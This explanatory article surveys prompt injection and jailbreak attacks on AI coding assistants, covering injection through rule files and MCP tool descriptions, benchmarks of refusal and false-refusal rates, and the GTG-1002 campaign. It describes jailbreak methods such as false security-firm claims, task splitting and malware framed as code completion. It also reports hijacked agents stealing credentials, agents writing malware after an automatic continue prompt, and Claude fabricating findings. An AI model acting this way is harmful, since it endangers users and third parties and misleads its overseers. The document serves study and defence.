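# Prompt injection and jailbreak attacks on AI coding assistants

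## Coding assistants, their attackers and their victims

An AI coding assistant uses a large language model to suggest, explain or write code. GitHub Copilot, Cursor, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code are among the best known. These products now also work as coding agents, which read files, run commands and call outside tools on their own, with the access rights of the developer who started them. A developer's machine tends to hold private source code, passwords and keys to cloud accounts, so an attacker has much to gain by steering the agent.

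Two groups of people attack coding assistants. The first group is users who want help that the model's developer trained it to refuse, such as help breaking into a computer system. Getting the model to give that help is called a jailbreak. The second group leaves instructions in a file, bug report or web page for somebody else's assistant to read. This is called indirect prompt injection, and its first victim is the assistant's user.

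### From completion to agents

*Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026) reviews 78 earlier studies and sorts coding assistants into three generations, each of which gave attackers more opportunities.

Code completion came first, in a period Maloyan and Namiot date to 2020–2022. These tools looked at the code around the cursor and proposed the next lines. Maloyan and Namiot say attackers in this period could only manipulate the output or poison the training data by publishing bad code in the hope that a model would learn to imitate it. That is probably too narrow. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) points out that a completion engine also reads code that the project imports, and that an attacker can put instructions there.

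Chat assistants followed in 2022–2024. Developers could now ask questions in plain language and attach a file, a folder or a web address as context. Unit 42, the research team of the security vendor Palo Alto Networks, found that the assistant inserts such attachments into the conversation as a message before the user's own. In a simulated attack, the team attached a sample of social media posts, one of which contained planted instructions, and asked for a program to analyse them. The assistant included a backdoor in the program, a function that would fetch commands from the attacker's server and run them. The planted text did not need to name a programming language. For the attack to work, the developer still had to accept the code and run it.

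From 2024 on, agents removed most of that dependence. In *How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) explain that a successful attack on a chatbot produces bad text, which the user can read and reject, whereas an agent can install packages, change files and send data over the network before anyone has read anything. They describe the possible damage using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' tactics and techniques. In their tests, hijacked assistants searched the disk for login keys, created new user accounts and set up scheduled jobs to keep the attacker's access open. The attacker did not have to script this in detail. An assistant told to find cloud credentials first scanned the whole disk, which was slow, and then narrowed the search to the home directory.

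How much the developer sees of this depends on a setting. An agent can ask for permission before each command, but developers soon tire of the questions, and most products offer auto-approval, which lets the agent run commands without asking each time. Claude Code's "auto mode" is an intermediate option. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a classifier checks each action and tries to block any that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the developer's environment. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Willison, a software developer who has written about these attacks since 2022, reported in August 2026 that Anthropic was making auto mode the default on most of its plans. So for many developers, software now checks most of the actions they used to approve themselves.

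### What the model reads

A language model processes a single sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words) called its context. In a coding agent, the user's request is only a small part of the context.

Claude Code is a convenient example because Anthropic documents the order in which it loads information. According to Anthropic's *Explore the context window*, the system prompt always comes first. It contains the vendor's core instructions on behaviour and tool use and takes up about 4,200 tokens in the illustration, and the user never sees it. Claude Code then loads the project's standing instructions, the agent's notes from earlier sessions, the recent history of the code repository, the names of available tools and one-line descriptions of "skills", which are packages of instructions for particular jobs. All of this happens before the user types anything. Anthropic also notes that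 each file the agent then opens adds its contents to the context, as do the results of commands and searches.

A rule file is a project file of standing instructions that a coding agent loads automatically. Claude Code looks for one named CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, Cursor has used .cursorrules, and Copilot has .github/copilot-instructions.md. Rule files are part of the project, so a developer who downloads a stranger's repository may also be downloading the stranger's instructions. When a session grows too long, Claude Code replaces the conversation with a summary and then reloads the main rule file. Anthropic recommends that file for any rule that must remain in effect after this process, but an attacker's instruction placed there would remain in effect too.

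The other ingredient is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that connects language models to outside tools and data. According to Maloyan and Namiot, an MCP server can offer three things: resources, which are data to read; prompts, which are reusable templates of instructions; and tools, which are functions the model can call. Each tool's publisher writes a description of it in ordinary language, which the model uses to determine when to call the tool. Anthropic explains that Claude Code, by default, loads only the tool names at the start and fetches the full definitions when a task requires them. This saves space, but the publisher still writes the definitions.

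When an agent starts work, its context may already contain text from the vendor, the user, the last person to edit the rule file, the publishers of several tools, and members of the public who have filed bug reports. Only some of these people are entitled to give the agent instructions.

### Why a model has no firm line between instruction and data

Programmers have met a version of this problem before. Databases take commands in a language called SQL, and many early websites built those commands by pasting a visitor's input into a prewritten string. A visitor who typed a fragment of SQL in place of a name could get the database to run it. Parameterised queries fixed this by sending the command and the input separately, so that the database never treats the input as a command.

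The name "prompt injection" comes from this comparison. In September 2022 Riley Goodside posted examples in which GPT-3 was asked to translate a sentence and instead followed an order contained in it. Willison (2022) proposed the name the next day in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, because applications built on GPT-3 joined their own instructions to a stranger's text in one string, as the careless websites had. He hoped for something like a parameterised query for language models, but by April 2023 he had added a note that this looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, with the current architecture.

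*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains why prompt injection may never be fully fixed in the way SQL injection was. A database engine handles commands and data differently, so engineers can enforce the separation. A language model only predicts the next token from all the tokens so far, so the rule file, the request and the bug report all go into the same calculation, whatever the designers intend. David C prefers to compare prompt injection to an older idea from computer security, the confused deputy, which is a program with high privileges that someone with low privileges tricks into using them. Classical confused deputies can be repaired, but he calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy".

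Model developers use special tags to mark which text comes from the system prompt, the user, the model itself or a tool. They train the model to rank these sources, so that it should treat tool output as information and never as instructions. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) tested how well this works by examining models' internal states. The researchers trained probes, small classifiers that read those states, on identical passages under different tags, so that the probes could learn only the effect of the tag. They then ran an ordinary conversation about gardening through gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model. With the correct tags, the probes gave passages in the style of the model's own reasoning an average 85% probability of being reasoning. The figure was 83% without any tags and 85% with the whole conversation under the user's tag, so the style of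 the text determined the result and the tags had almost no effect.

The same confusion helps an outsider, because a model can mistake a command in a web page for the user's words if it sounds like something a user would write. Across 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data, Ye and colleagues found that attacks succeeded more often as measured confusion rose, from 2% in the group with the least confusion to 70% in the group with the most.

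Not every planted instruction works. Training has made recent models much harder to mislead, and Willison describes a public challenge in which some 6,000 attempts by e-mail failed to get a secret out of an assistant running Claude Opus 4.6. He adds that this doesn't guarantee a more sophisticated attacker would fail. That seems right, because training only makes a model tend to ignore strangers' instructions and doesn't prevent their text from counting as an order. David C's pessimism is also about the model, not everything around it. Engineers can put an agent in a sandbox, which limits the files, programs and network addresses it can reach whether or not the model has been fooled.

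### Jailbreak, direct injection and indirect injection

In a jailbreak, the user's input gets a model to give help that its developer trained it to refuse. In direct prompt injection, the user's input overrides the instructions of whoever built the application, for example by making a company's programming tutor reveal its confidential system prompt. In indirect prompt injection, a third party hides instructions in content that the model reads, and the model follows them as if its user had given them. The text of these hidden instructions is called the payload.

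Greshake and colleagues introduced indirect prompt injection by asking what happens if someone other than the user prompts the model. They observed that, until then, most people who practised prompt injection had been attacking their own sessions.

| | Jailbreak | Direct prompt injection | Indirect prompt injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who attacks | The user | The user of somebody's application | An outsider with no access to the session |
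| What the attacker controls | The request, and often the whole conversation | The input field of the application | A file, issue, web page, tool description or tool result |
| Who is harmed | Mostly third parties, such as the target of a cyberattack | The application's developer or operator | The user, the user's employer and the people who run their software |
| Which trust boundary breaks | Between the model developer's safety rules and the user's wishes | Between the application developer's instructions and the user's input | Between the user's instructions and other people's content |

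Not everyone divides the field this way. Willison (2024) complained that people kept saying "prompt injection" when they meant jailbreaking. His definitions, reproduced in maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*, make injection an attack on an application that joins trusted and untrusted text, and jailbreaking an attack on a model's own safety filters. But Pillar Security's *The terminology problem causing security teams real risks* notes that two widely used lists of AI security risks, the OWASP Top 10 for language model applications and MITRE ATLAS, classify jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection. Ye and colleagues nearly reverse this, treating jailbreaking in chat as the broader category and only part of it as injection. Each scheme has some logic, since the same wording trick can serve both kinds of attack. The differences matter in practice when a company buys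 "prompt injection protection" and later learns that the product only screens what its own staff type.

Some cases are hard to place in the table. Greshake and colleagues describe attackers who trick a user into copying text from a web page and pasting it into the chat. Although the payload arrives through the user's own input, the case belongs with indirect injection because the attacker is an outsider and the user is the victim. A harder case came in August 2026, when the security researcher Johann Rehberger got Claude Code to download an archive and unwittingly run a malicious file from inside it. Willison first filed this under prompt injection, then accepted a reader's objection that the model had never followed a malicious instruction but had done ordinary work in an environment set up by an attacker. When an agent exceeds its task with no attacker involved, Anthropic lists the failure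 separately from prompt injection, under overeager behaviour and honest mistakes.

### Three levels of attacker, five objectives

Maloyan and Namiot rank outside attackers by capability. A content injector (level 1) can write in places open to the public, such as issues, proposed code changes, code comments, documentation and web pages. A tool publisher (level 2) can also release MCP servers, skills or editor extensions, perhaps through an official marketplace. A network attacker (level 3) can also intercept or redirect traffic between an agent and the services it uses. Attackers at all three levels are assumed to be unable to change the system prompt, interfere with the channel between user and agent, or reach the user's machine except through what the agent exposes. The ranking leaves out jailbreaking users, who can already give the assistant instructions directly.

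The ranking is meant to follow sophistication, but the second level requires only slightly more than the first. Liu and colleagues report that a person needs only one text file and a week-old GitHub account to publish a skill, and that nobody reviews the skill for security.

The attacker may be after any of five things:

- Data exfiltration, which means moving private data such as source code or passwords out to a place the attacker can read.
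- Code injection: getting a backdoor, malware or a vulnerability into the software under development.
- Privilege escalation, or gaining wider access than the agent had at first, either on the same system or on other services.
- Denial of service, for example by corrupting a project or using up paid resources.
- Persistence, which is access that outlasts the session, through a changed configuration file or an installed backdoor.

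The victims depend on the attack. A stolen password affects the developer and their employer, while a backdoor that ships unnoticed in a product affects everyone who installs it, including people who have never used a coding assistant.

Maloyan and Namiot also divide the last column of the table into narrower security boundaries. Instructions from the user should outrank outside content, and the agent should treat what a tool returns as data. One tool should not be able to change how the agent uses another. Past sessions should not affect the security of the present one. An attack may cross several of these boundaries in turn, as when a bug report causes an agent to save false information in notes that it will load in a later session.

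The paper's categories are more dependable than its numbers. The abstract gives totals of 42 attack techniques and 18 defences, while the body gives 31 and 12. The abstract dates the studies to 2021–2026, but the method section limits the search to January 2024 through December 2025. The paper also states that 73% of tested platforms fail to enforce at least one trust boundary, but the authors ran no replication experiments, and 73% is not a possible share of the five products in their platform comparison.

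## Testing whether a model helps with cyberattacks when asked

A user needs a jailbreak only if the model refuses the plain request. Testers therefore start by asking the model for help with cyberattacks without using any tricks. The model's compliance rate is the share of harmful requests for which it gives useful help. Most of these tests involve only a user and a model, and leave out the project files, tools and third-party text that a coding assistant normally works with.

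*Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (Young and Moody, 2026) reviews thirteen sets of test prompts and calls Meta's CyberSecEval the longest-running series. *Purple Llama CYBERSECEVAL* (Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues, 2023) introduced the first version in December 2023, with two tests. One counts how often a model writes insecure code when given ordinary programming tasks. The other, the cyberattack helpfulness test, measures whether a model complies when asked to help with a cyberattack.

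### How CyberSecEval builds and scores its requests

To build the helpfulness test, security engineers who specialise in attack wrote three kinds of sentence fragment: an opening that identifies who is asking, a middle part that specifies the kind of help they want, and a reference to a technique from MITRE ATT&CK, such as scanning a network for open services. Bhatt and colleagues combined every opening with every middle part and every technique, then had one of Meta's own models, Llama-70b-chat, rewrite the resulting sentences to be more varied and complex. The final set has 1,000 prompts, 100 for each of ten ATT&CK categories. The categories follow the course of an attack, from reconnaissance (gathering information about a target) and discovery (finding the machines on its network) to evasion of detection and exfiltration.

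The model under test answers each prompt three times. A pattern matcher, which is a simple program that looks for the usual wording of a refusal, picks out the answers that plainly decline. The rest go to two judge models. (A judge model is a second language model that decides whether a tested model's answer counts as a failure.) Llama-70b-chat writes a commentary on what the answer would mean for a cyberattack, and CodeLlama-13b reads the answer together with the commentary and decides whether it is malicious. To count as helpful, an answer has to address the request directly and contribute significantly to carrying it out, either with code or with guidance. The final score is:

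compliance rate = malicious responses / all responses

With 1,000 prompts and three answers each, a model that gave harmful help 1,500 times would score 50%.

Bhatt and colleagues tested seven models from the Llama 2, Code Llama and OpenAI GPT families. Average compliance was 52% in their results section and 53% in their introduction and conclusion. Code Llama, which is Llama 2 with further training on code, complied more often than Llama 2. They suggest this is because Code Llama is better at coding and may have had less safety training. Their scoring rule can't separate these two explanations because it counts incompetent answers as harmless. If two models are equally willing to help an attacker, the one that writes better code will be scored as more compliant.

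### Correcting for the judges' mistakes

The judge models make mistakes, and Bhatt and colleagues estimated how many by reading 465 randomly chosen responses themselves. Precision was 94%, meaning that 94% of the responses the automated method marked as malicious really were. Recall was 84%, meaning that the method caught 84% of the responses that really were malicious. Imperfect precision makes the compliance rate too high and imperfect recall makes it too low. To correct for both, one multiplies the observed rate by precision, which takes out the false alarms, and divides by recall, which puts back the missed cases:

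true rate ≈ 0.52 × 0.94 / 0.84 ≈ 0.58

So these models probably complied with about 58% of the requests, or 59% if one starts from the paper's other average.

Applying the same factor to every later model would be a mistake, because precision depends on how many malicious responses there are to find. In the 2023 results, the method marked 52 of every 100 responses as malicious and was wrong about 3 of them, which is about 7% of the 42 harmless responses. If that 7% stayed the same for a much safer model that gave malicious help only 5% of the time, the method would catch 4 of the 5 malicious responses in every 100 and wrongly flag about 7 of the 95 harmless ones, for an observed rate of 11%. The real error would probably be smaller, since the pattern matcher filters out plain refusals before they reach the judges. Even so, the judges' mistakes could overstate compliance in models that rarely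 comply, whereas in 2023 they understated it in models that often did.

### Whether the requests are really malicious

Judge error is a smaller problem than the choice of requests. Bhatt and colleagues point out that code is not malicious or benign in itself, since someone could use a script that encrypts a home directory to protect their own files or to hold another person's for ransom. They say this is why they focused on intent and tested openly malicious requests.

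The printed sample fragments don't fit this description. The speaker in the openings is a researcher, a security analyst or a security tester. Two of the three middle parts ask for something "benign". One of the techniques is a port scan, which administrators routinely run on their own networks. The finished example prompt still sets the attack in a simulated network, so the rewriting did not remove this kind of framing either. If a self-described researcher asks for a harmless example of a port scan and the model provides one, the test may well record a failure.

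An attacker could claim to be a researcher, and a developer might reasonably want its model to refuse some of these requests. But a model that complies is accepting a plausible claim about who is asking, so the 52% doesn't measure how often it helps with a declared crime.

The same confusion affects one of the paper's main findings, the claim that models refuse more often in "dual use" cases, where the request could plausibly serve an innocent purpose. The results by category show the opposite. Models refused most often when the request concerned evasion or execution (running the attacker's code on a machine), which have fewer innocent uses. They helped most often with discovery and reconnaissance requests, which Bhatt and colleagues themselves describe as more ambiguous. The claim looks like a slip, although the 2024 follow-up repeats both the claim and the results that contradict it. Another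 sentence about the same chart, taken literally, means that models refused more than 61% of requests in every category, which is hard to reconcile with an average compliance rate of 52%.

The test also covers only one exchange, in English. A real user could ask for more detail, or paste in an error message and have the model repair its code. Bhatt and colleagues acknowledge this limit and say they did not check whether the pieces of offensive code would combine into a full attack. Their procedure never runs the code. It counts an answer as compliant if a judge model rates it as useful.

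### The 2024 follow-up and false refusals

Meta repeated the test on newer models in March and April 2024. Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues (2024) report in *CYBERSECEVAL 2* that average compliance fell from 52% to 28%. The gap between the most and least refused groups of categories also shrank, from 34 percentage points to 10. The researchers interpret the fall in compliance as a sign that developers had begun to take the problem seriously, since a model is unlikely to refuse a technical question outright unless somebody has trained it to.

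That is plausible, but the two averages cover different models. The second group included Llama 3, GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Pro as well as Code Llama. Bhatt and colleagues note that some of the closed models may also have had extra filters, so even the comparison within the second group is not quite fair.

The more lasting contribution of the follow-up was a second measurement. A model could score a perfect 0% for compliance by refusing to discuss security at all, and it would then be of no use to the people who defend networks. Bhatt and colleagues therefore defined the false refusal rate, which is the share of harmless requests that a model refuses because it takes them for harmful ones:

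false refusal rate = harmless requests refused as harmful / all harmless requests

A new set of borderline prompts tests how often models refuse cybersecurity requests that may look suspicious but have no malicious intent. Several models refused fewer than 15% of these prompts, while CodeLlama-70B refused 70%.

This appears to be the same model that Bhatt and colleagues single out, a page earlier, for refusing attack requests much more reliably than other Code Llama models. The two rates together suggest that it had become prone to refusing cybersecurity requests in general, although it was a success by the compliance rate alone.

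Adding a filter can also reduce harmful responses but increase false refusals. *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024), by Wan and colleagues at Meta, covers Llama Guard 3, a separate model that screens the main model's inputs and outputs. When the filter screened both requests and answers, it cut harmful responses by 50.4% for the largest Llama 3 model and 53.9% for the next largest. The false refusal rate was 10%, but fell to 2% when the filter screened only the answers. Without the filter, the Llama 3 models refused about as often as their competitors. They refused more in severe categories such as privilege escalation and less in milder ones such as network reconnaissance. This pattern matches the 2023 category results but not the dual-use claim.

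The 52% and 28% figures are for models from 2023 and early 2024, respectively, so they are weak evidence of what a coding assistant will do today.

### Requests for malicious code

CyberSecEval can count an answer as helpful if it contains either code or advice. Several later benchmarks concentrate on code, and some start from real malware. For *RMCBench*, Chen, Ning and colleagues (2024) collected 392 popular GitHub repositories related to malware and had ChatGPT-3.5 summarise what the code did. Two of the researchers checked the summaries by hand and turned them into 182 requests, each asking a model to write a program with the function described. Eighty requests contained an obvious keyword, such as "virus" or "attack", and the other 102 described the function in neutral language.

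The eleven models tested refused 60.80% of the requests with keywords and 28.43% of those without. The two groups contain different requests, so some of the difference may come from what the programs were for. The gap is still large and suggests that these models were reacting to the words in a request as much as to what the program would do.

Chen and colleagues also gave the models malicious code directly. On average, the models refused 15.36% of requests to fill in a missing part and 7.29% of requests to translate the code into another programming language. These results matter more for coding assistants than the keyword result, because their users normally start from existing code. Llama-2-13B had the highest overall refusal rate, at only 48.84%, and ChatGPT-4 came sixth with 35.73%. The benchmark's average refusal rate of 28.71% includes 100 requests with jailbreak wording, and without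 them it is about 27%.

Whether the resulting programs work is a separate matter. Guo and colleagues' *RedCode* (2024) takes a step towards finding out. In its code-writing part, an agent gets 160 prompts based on families of malware. Each prompt consists of the outline of a function and a description of what it should do, and the agent has to write the rest. Language models then grade the result, and so does VirusTotal, a service that scans files with many antivirus programs. According to Young and Moody, more capable models such as GPT-4 produced more sophisticated and effective malware. The antivirus check is less subjective than a judge model's opinion, although it mostly establishes that the code resembles known malware. A program could trigger the scanners and fail to run, or run without triggering them. (A second and much larger part of *RedCode*, with 4,050 prompts, tests whether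 agents will execute risky code, which is a different question from whether they will write it.)

One part of JAWS-Bench, a 2025 benchmark by Saha and colleagues, gives coding agents the 182 plain requests from RMCBench in an empty workspace and checks whether the resulting code runs. Young and Moody report that the agents accepted 61% of the requests on average, while 27% led to code that ran from start to finish. A compliance rate may therefore be more than double the rate at which an attacker gets a program that runs, at least on the first attempt.

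Code-specialised models sometimes refuse malicious requests more often than general models do. In *LLMs Caught in the Crossfire*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2025) wrote 320 malicious programming requests by hand for the MalwareBench benchmark and tested them on 29 models. The models refused 60.93% of the requests on average, and 39.92% when jailbreaks were added. Without jailbreaks, code-specialised models refused 70.56% of the time and general models 51.19%, the reverse of what Bhatt and colleagues found in 2023.

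The two results may not conflict, because they come from different models and different requests. MalwareBench includes some very small code models, one with only 350 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). Li and colleagues describe a "passive defense" in smaller models, which seems to mean that these models are safe because they can't write the malware, and that safety training has little to do with it.

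### How much depends on the judge

Li and colleagues also had three judge models grade the same answers. The refusal rates below come from their overall results, which include jailbroken requests.

| Tested model | Refusals according to GPT-4o | According to GPT-4o-mini | According to Llama 3.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1-preview | 76% | 79% | 77% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 25% | 50% | 26% |
| WizardCoder 33B | 50% | 53% | 14% |
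| StarCoder2 15B | 41% | 74% | 27% |
| Average of all 29 models | 45% | 63% | 41% |

All three judges agree about o1-preview, presumably because its refusals are easy to recognise. They disagree sharply about StarCoder2, a code model that often gives poor answers. A judge has to decide whether a rambling, useless reply counts as a refusal. That decision can change a model's score by more than 40 points, which is larger than most of the differences these benchmarks report between models.

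Li and colleagues had three human experts label 300 responses to check which judge came closest to the experts' labels. GPT-4o disagreed with the experts about whether a response was a refusal in roughly 10% of cases, and GPT-4o-mini in 26%. Nearly all of GPT-4o-mini's errors were failures to detect help that the experts had recognised. A developer who used GPT-4o-mini to save money would probably conclude that the model being tested was safer than it is.

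This sort of check is uncommon. None of the thirteen prompt sets in Young and Moody's review comes with a standard measure of how much raters agree, beyond chance, on what counts as a refusal. The sets also range from 100 to 12,662 prompts and mix different kinds of request. Young and Moody conclude that researchers cannot compare refusal rates across sets, and they decline to calculate a combined average. That seems right, and it also means that the 52% from 2023 and the later benchmarks' figures should not be treated as a trend.

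Some prompt sets mix requests for code with requests for knowledge. A prompt may ask for a working keylogger (a program that records what somebody types) or for an explanation of how keyloggers work. A model that grants the first request gives the user something to run, whereas the user would still have to turn the explanation into a program. Young and Moody (2026), in *Code as a Weapon*, used a majority vote of five judge models to classify 6,675 prompts from eight existing sets. The vote labeled 4,748 as requests for code and 1,923 as requests for knowledge. All five judges agreed on 76.9% of the prompts. An earlier panel of five different judges had given the same label to 94.45% of the prompts that both panels classified.

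So the labels don't depend much on which language models do the sorting, though the models might all make the same mistake. The distinction also seems to affect how models behave. In an unpublished test that Young and Moody mention, all thirteen code-specialised models refused requests for knowledge more often than matching requests for code, by 4.5 to 71.8 percentage points. If this holds up, coding models are most dangerous when asked for code, the kind of request they accept more readily.

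Sorting prompts this way doesn't settle whether a model should refuse them. The collection includes 1,377 prompts from the Scam2Prompt benchmark, which read like normal requests from developers and never state a malicious purpose. They were included because they led models to put links to scam websites in the code. A model should respond to such a request by writing the program without the scam link. Refusing would improve its score on a simple compliance test, but it is the error that the false refusal rate is meant to measure.

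### More recent scores from Anthropic

Anthropic tests its models for malicious coding and publishes the results in system cards, the reports on tests and safeguards that a developer releases with a model. The news report *Anthropic’s new model is its latest frontier in the AI agent battle* gives results for Claude Opus 4.5, which refused all 150 malicious requests in a test of agentic coding. The model did worse in a Claude Code test that covered malware and code for destructive denial-of-service attacks. A model's results can therefore differ between settings, which is a reason to test the product that people use.

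*Claude Code*, a third party's summary of material from Anthropic's April 2026 system card, gives figures for two newer models. The tests ran inside Claude Code and included malicious, dual-use and harmless tasks:

| Model | Malicious tasks refused | Dual-use and harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 80.94% | 97.47% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 96.72% | 92.75% |

Both refusal rates are above the averages that RMCBench and MalwareBench found, although some individual models in MalwareBench scored about as high as Sonnet 4.6. These results can't be compared directly because the requests were different. The comparison between the two models is also imperfect, because only Sonnet 4.6 had an extra reminder attached to its file tool. The reminder would probably make a model more careful, so the real difference in refusals could be larger. The last column can't be converted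 exactly into a false refusal rate, since a model can fail a harmless task without refusing it.

With those reservations, the table gives an idea of how stricter refusal affects legitimate users. If 1 in 100 security-related requests is malicious, then out of 10,000 requests, Sonnet 4.6 would let through about 19 of the 100 malicious ones and Mythos Preview about 3. But Sonnet 4.6 would fail to help with about 250 of the 9,900 legitimate requests, and Mythos Preview about 720. Mythos Preview would therefore stop 16 more malicious requests but leave nearly 470 more legitimate ones unanswered. In practice that second number would be lower, because most legitimate requests are less suspicious than those in the test. Whether the stricter refusal is worthwhile depends on how much harm each of the 16 malicious requests could do, and for destructive malware it may well be.

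Claude Sonnet 5 shows the same tradeoff. According to its system card, it refuses malicious cyber requests in Claude Code much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refuses more requests that it should have accepted. Anthropic calls these results "more mixed" than its other results on agents. In other tests of potentially harmful requests, Anthropic found that Sonnet 5 tends to raise concerns earlier in the conversation, for example by asking what a piece of work is for before starting it. Such a question inconveniences an honest user less than a refusal would, but CyberSecEval's single-exchange format gives the user no chance to answer.

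## Jailbreaks that obtain refused cyberattack help

A penetration tester breaks into computer systems at their owner's request, to find weaknesses before a criminal does. Like a criminal, the tester guesses passwords, writes exploits (programs that take advantage of a particular vulnerability) and moves from one machine to the next. In describing the requests that its Claude Fable 5 model blocks, Anthropic says the difference is who is doing the work and under what authorisation. A coding assistant can't verify either, because it has only the request, the code and whatever users say about themselves.

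The model has to infer the purpose of a request. Jailbreaks work by making a harmful purpose look harmless or by hiding it.

### How users get round a refusal

The simplest method is for a user to claim that they work for a security firm or have the target's permission. The model can't verify these claims, and developers can't just train it to distrust them, because real security staff make them too.

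A user can also split an attack into parts that have innocent uses and request each one separately, perhaps in different sessions. For example, administrators routinely scan networks, test logins and export databases. The parts reveal an attack only in combination, so a model with access to only one part at a time can't detect it.

An attacker can also spread a request over several turns of one conversation, where the model still has the earlier messages in its context. In each message, the attacker asks for only a little more than in the one before. A model that mostly evaluates the latest message may fail to detect the escalation.

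The method most specific to coding assistants is to disguise the request as code to complete. The user puts a half-written malicious program in the workspace and asks for the missing part. These products are built to fill gaps in code, and the user doesn't have to state a purpose. Chen and colleagues found low refusal rates for completing and translating malicious code, which suggests that the method works without further tricks.

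Attackers can combine these methods. They can also change the wording to get past models and filters that react to vocabulary, for instance by leaving out words such as "virus" or drawing them in ASCII art (large letters made of keyboard characters).

### Requests spread over a conversation

In *MoCHA*, Zhou, Wahed and colleagues (2025) measured how much splitting up a request helps. They wrote 387 short descriptions of malware in 13 categories and had a language model expand them into 1,821 malicious requests. From these they generated 5,430 single-message jailbreaks and 3,601 conversations that each split a malicious job into up to five smaller requests. Most of this material is for training. The tests use two sets of 200 prompts. One set covers only logic bombs, malware that lies dormant until some condition is met, which the researchers kept out of the training data.

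Commercial models rejected between 13% and 54.5% of the test prompts on average, and open models between 2.5% and 49%. Rejections fell sharply when the request came in pieces, by 45 percentage points for GPT-4o and 54 for Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, which was otherwise one of the two most resistant models. Most of the models date from 2024.

The conversations also include other jailbreak tricks, so splitting may not explain the whole drop. Zhou and colleagues counted refusals and did not run the code, so nobody knows how often the answers would have combined into working malware.

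It is also unclear how many of these requests a model should refuse. In one of the paper's examples, the attacker asks for code that lists the folders in a directory and then for code that deletes directories, both of which programmers need. Zhou and colleagues sensibly want a model to step in when the malicious intent becomes evident, but a careful attacker can stop before that point and combine the code without the model's help.

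Extra training on the benchmark's own data raised the share of test prompts that Qwen2.5-Coder-14B rejected from 49% to 80%, while the model's average score on two coding benchmarks fell only from 80.1 to 79.3. The coding benchmarks consist of ordinary programming exercises, so they don't measure whether the model also began to refuse legitimate security work.

### Malware presented as unfinished code

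JAWS-Bench tests malicious requests disguised as code to complete, and checks whether the resulting code runs. In *Breaking the Code*, Saha, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave malicious tasks to OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, running it with seven language models. The previous section gave the results for an empty workspace, where the agent gets only a written request. In the second setting, the workspace contains one malicious file with a gap in it. In the third, it contains a malicious project of several files, missing the body of one function.

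A judge model first decides whether the agent complied and whether the output is harmful. A second agent then checks harmful output for syntax errors and runs it in a sandbox. The table shows averages across the six models for which the paper gives results in all three settings. Each row includes only cases counted in the row above.

| | Empty workspace (182 tasks) | One unfinished file (100) | Unfinished project (180) |
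|---|---|---|---|
| Agent complied | 56% | 78% | 84% |
| Output was harmful | 54% | 71% | 74% |
| Code had no syntax errors | 50% | 26% | 60% |
| Code ran to the end | 28% | 4% | 31% |

The first column may be a few points too low. The paper's main results give OpenAI's o1 a 23% success rate in the empty workspace, but the breakdown by request type implies about 45%.

Existing code raised compliance most among models that had resisted plain requests. GPT-4.1 complied with 33% of tasks in the empty workspace, 98% with one file and 97% with a whole project. The 4% in the last row doesn't indicate caution, because the agent often had trouble editing files. In about half of the single-file runs, it failed at least once to replace the placeholder that marked the gap, and in 11% it never did. An agent that was better at editing files would presumably have produced more working malware.

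But the attacker in the third setting already has nearly all of the malware. Saha and colleagues had an uncensored version of a Mistral model write each project in full, then removed one function. An attacker who can get complete malware this way has little need of a jailbreak. The 31% is therefore better evidence that agents fail to recognise malware in their own workspace than that they give criminals something new. A program that "ran to the end" finished without an error, but it may not have caused any damage.

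Saha and colleagues also compared agents with the bare models inside them, using the 80 openly malicious requests. On average, the bare models produced harmful output for 31% of requests and the agents for 45%. (The paper's headline figure of 1.6 times is an average of the seven models' separate ratios.) Judging from the logs, the increase seems to happen because OpenHands responds to a model's refusal by automatically telling it to continue. The model then makes a new plan in which the malware becomes an educational demonstration, and later steps turn the demonstration into a full program. GPT-4.1 was the exception, with a rate of 34% as a bare model and 15% as an agent, largely because it asked clarifying questions and the automated set-up had nobody to answer them.

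This weakness is in the software around the model, so it should be one of the easier ones to fix. An agent could stop when the model refuses.

At least some newer models still often comply with harmful requests. In *SKILLSHIELD*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran six models as coding agents on the RedCode benchmark. Without added defences, the agents complied with 46% to 80% of requests to execute harmful code. DeepSeek-V3.2 also wrote malware that a judge model scored at 7.76 out of 10 on average.

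### The GTG-1002 espionage campaign

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the best-documented use of these methods in a real attack. Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025 and attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group that it calls GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

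The operators told Claude that they worked for legitimate cybersecurity firms and were using it for defensive testing. Their software, built around Claude Code and MCP tools, also broke each attack into technical tasks, such as scanning for vulnerabilities or checking a password, and assigned them to separate instances of Claude. Each task looked legitimate by itself. The software kept track of the whole attack, so each instance could complete its task without information about the rest.

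A human chose each target. Claude then mapped the target's systems, looked for vulnerabilities and wrote exploits for them. After a human approved the break-in, Claude collected passwords and certificates, tested which systems they opened, and searched databases for material of intelligence value. Humans also approved the use of stolen credentials and decided which data to take. In one database operation that Anthropic describes, Claude spent two to six hours extracting password hashes, creating a backdoor account and sorting the stolen data by sensitivity. The human operator spent 5 to 20 minutes reviewing the results. Most of the tools were ordinary open-source programs for penetration testing.

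Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up, for example by claiming to have obtained credentials that did not work or presenting public information as an important discovery. The operators had to check everything, and Anthropic regards this as a remaining obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

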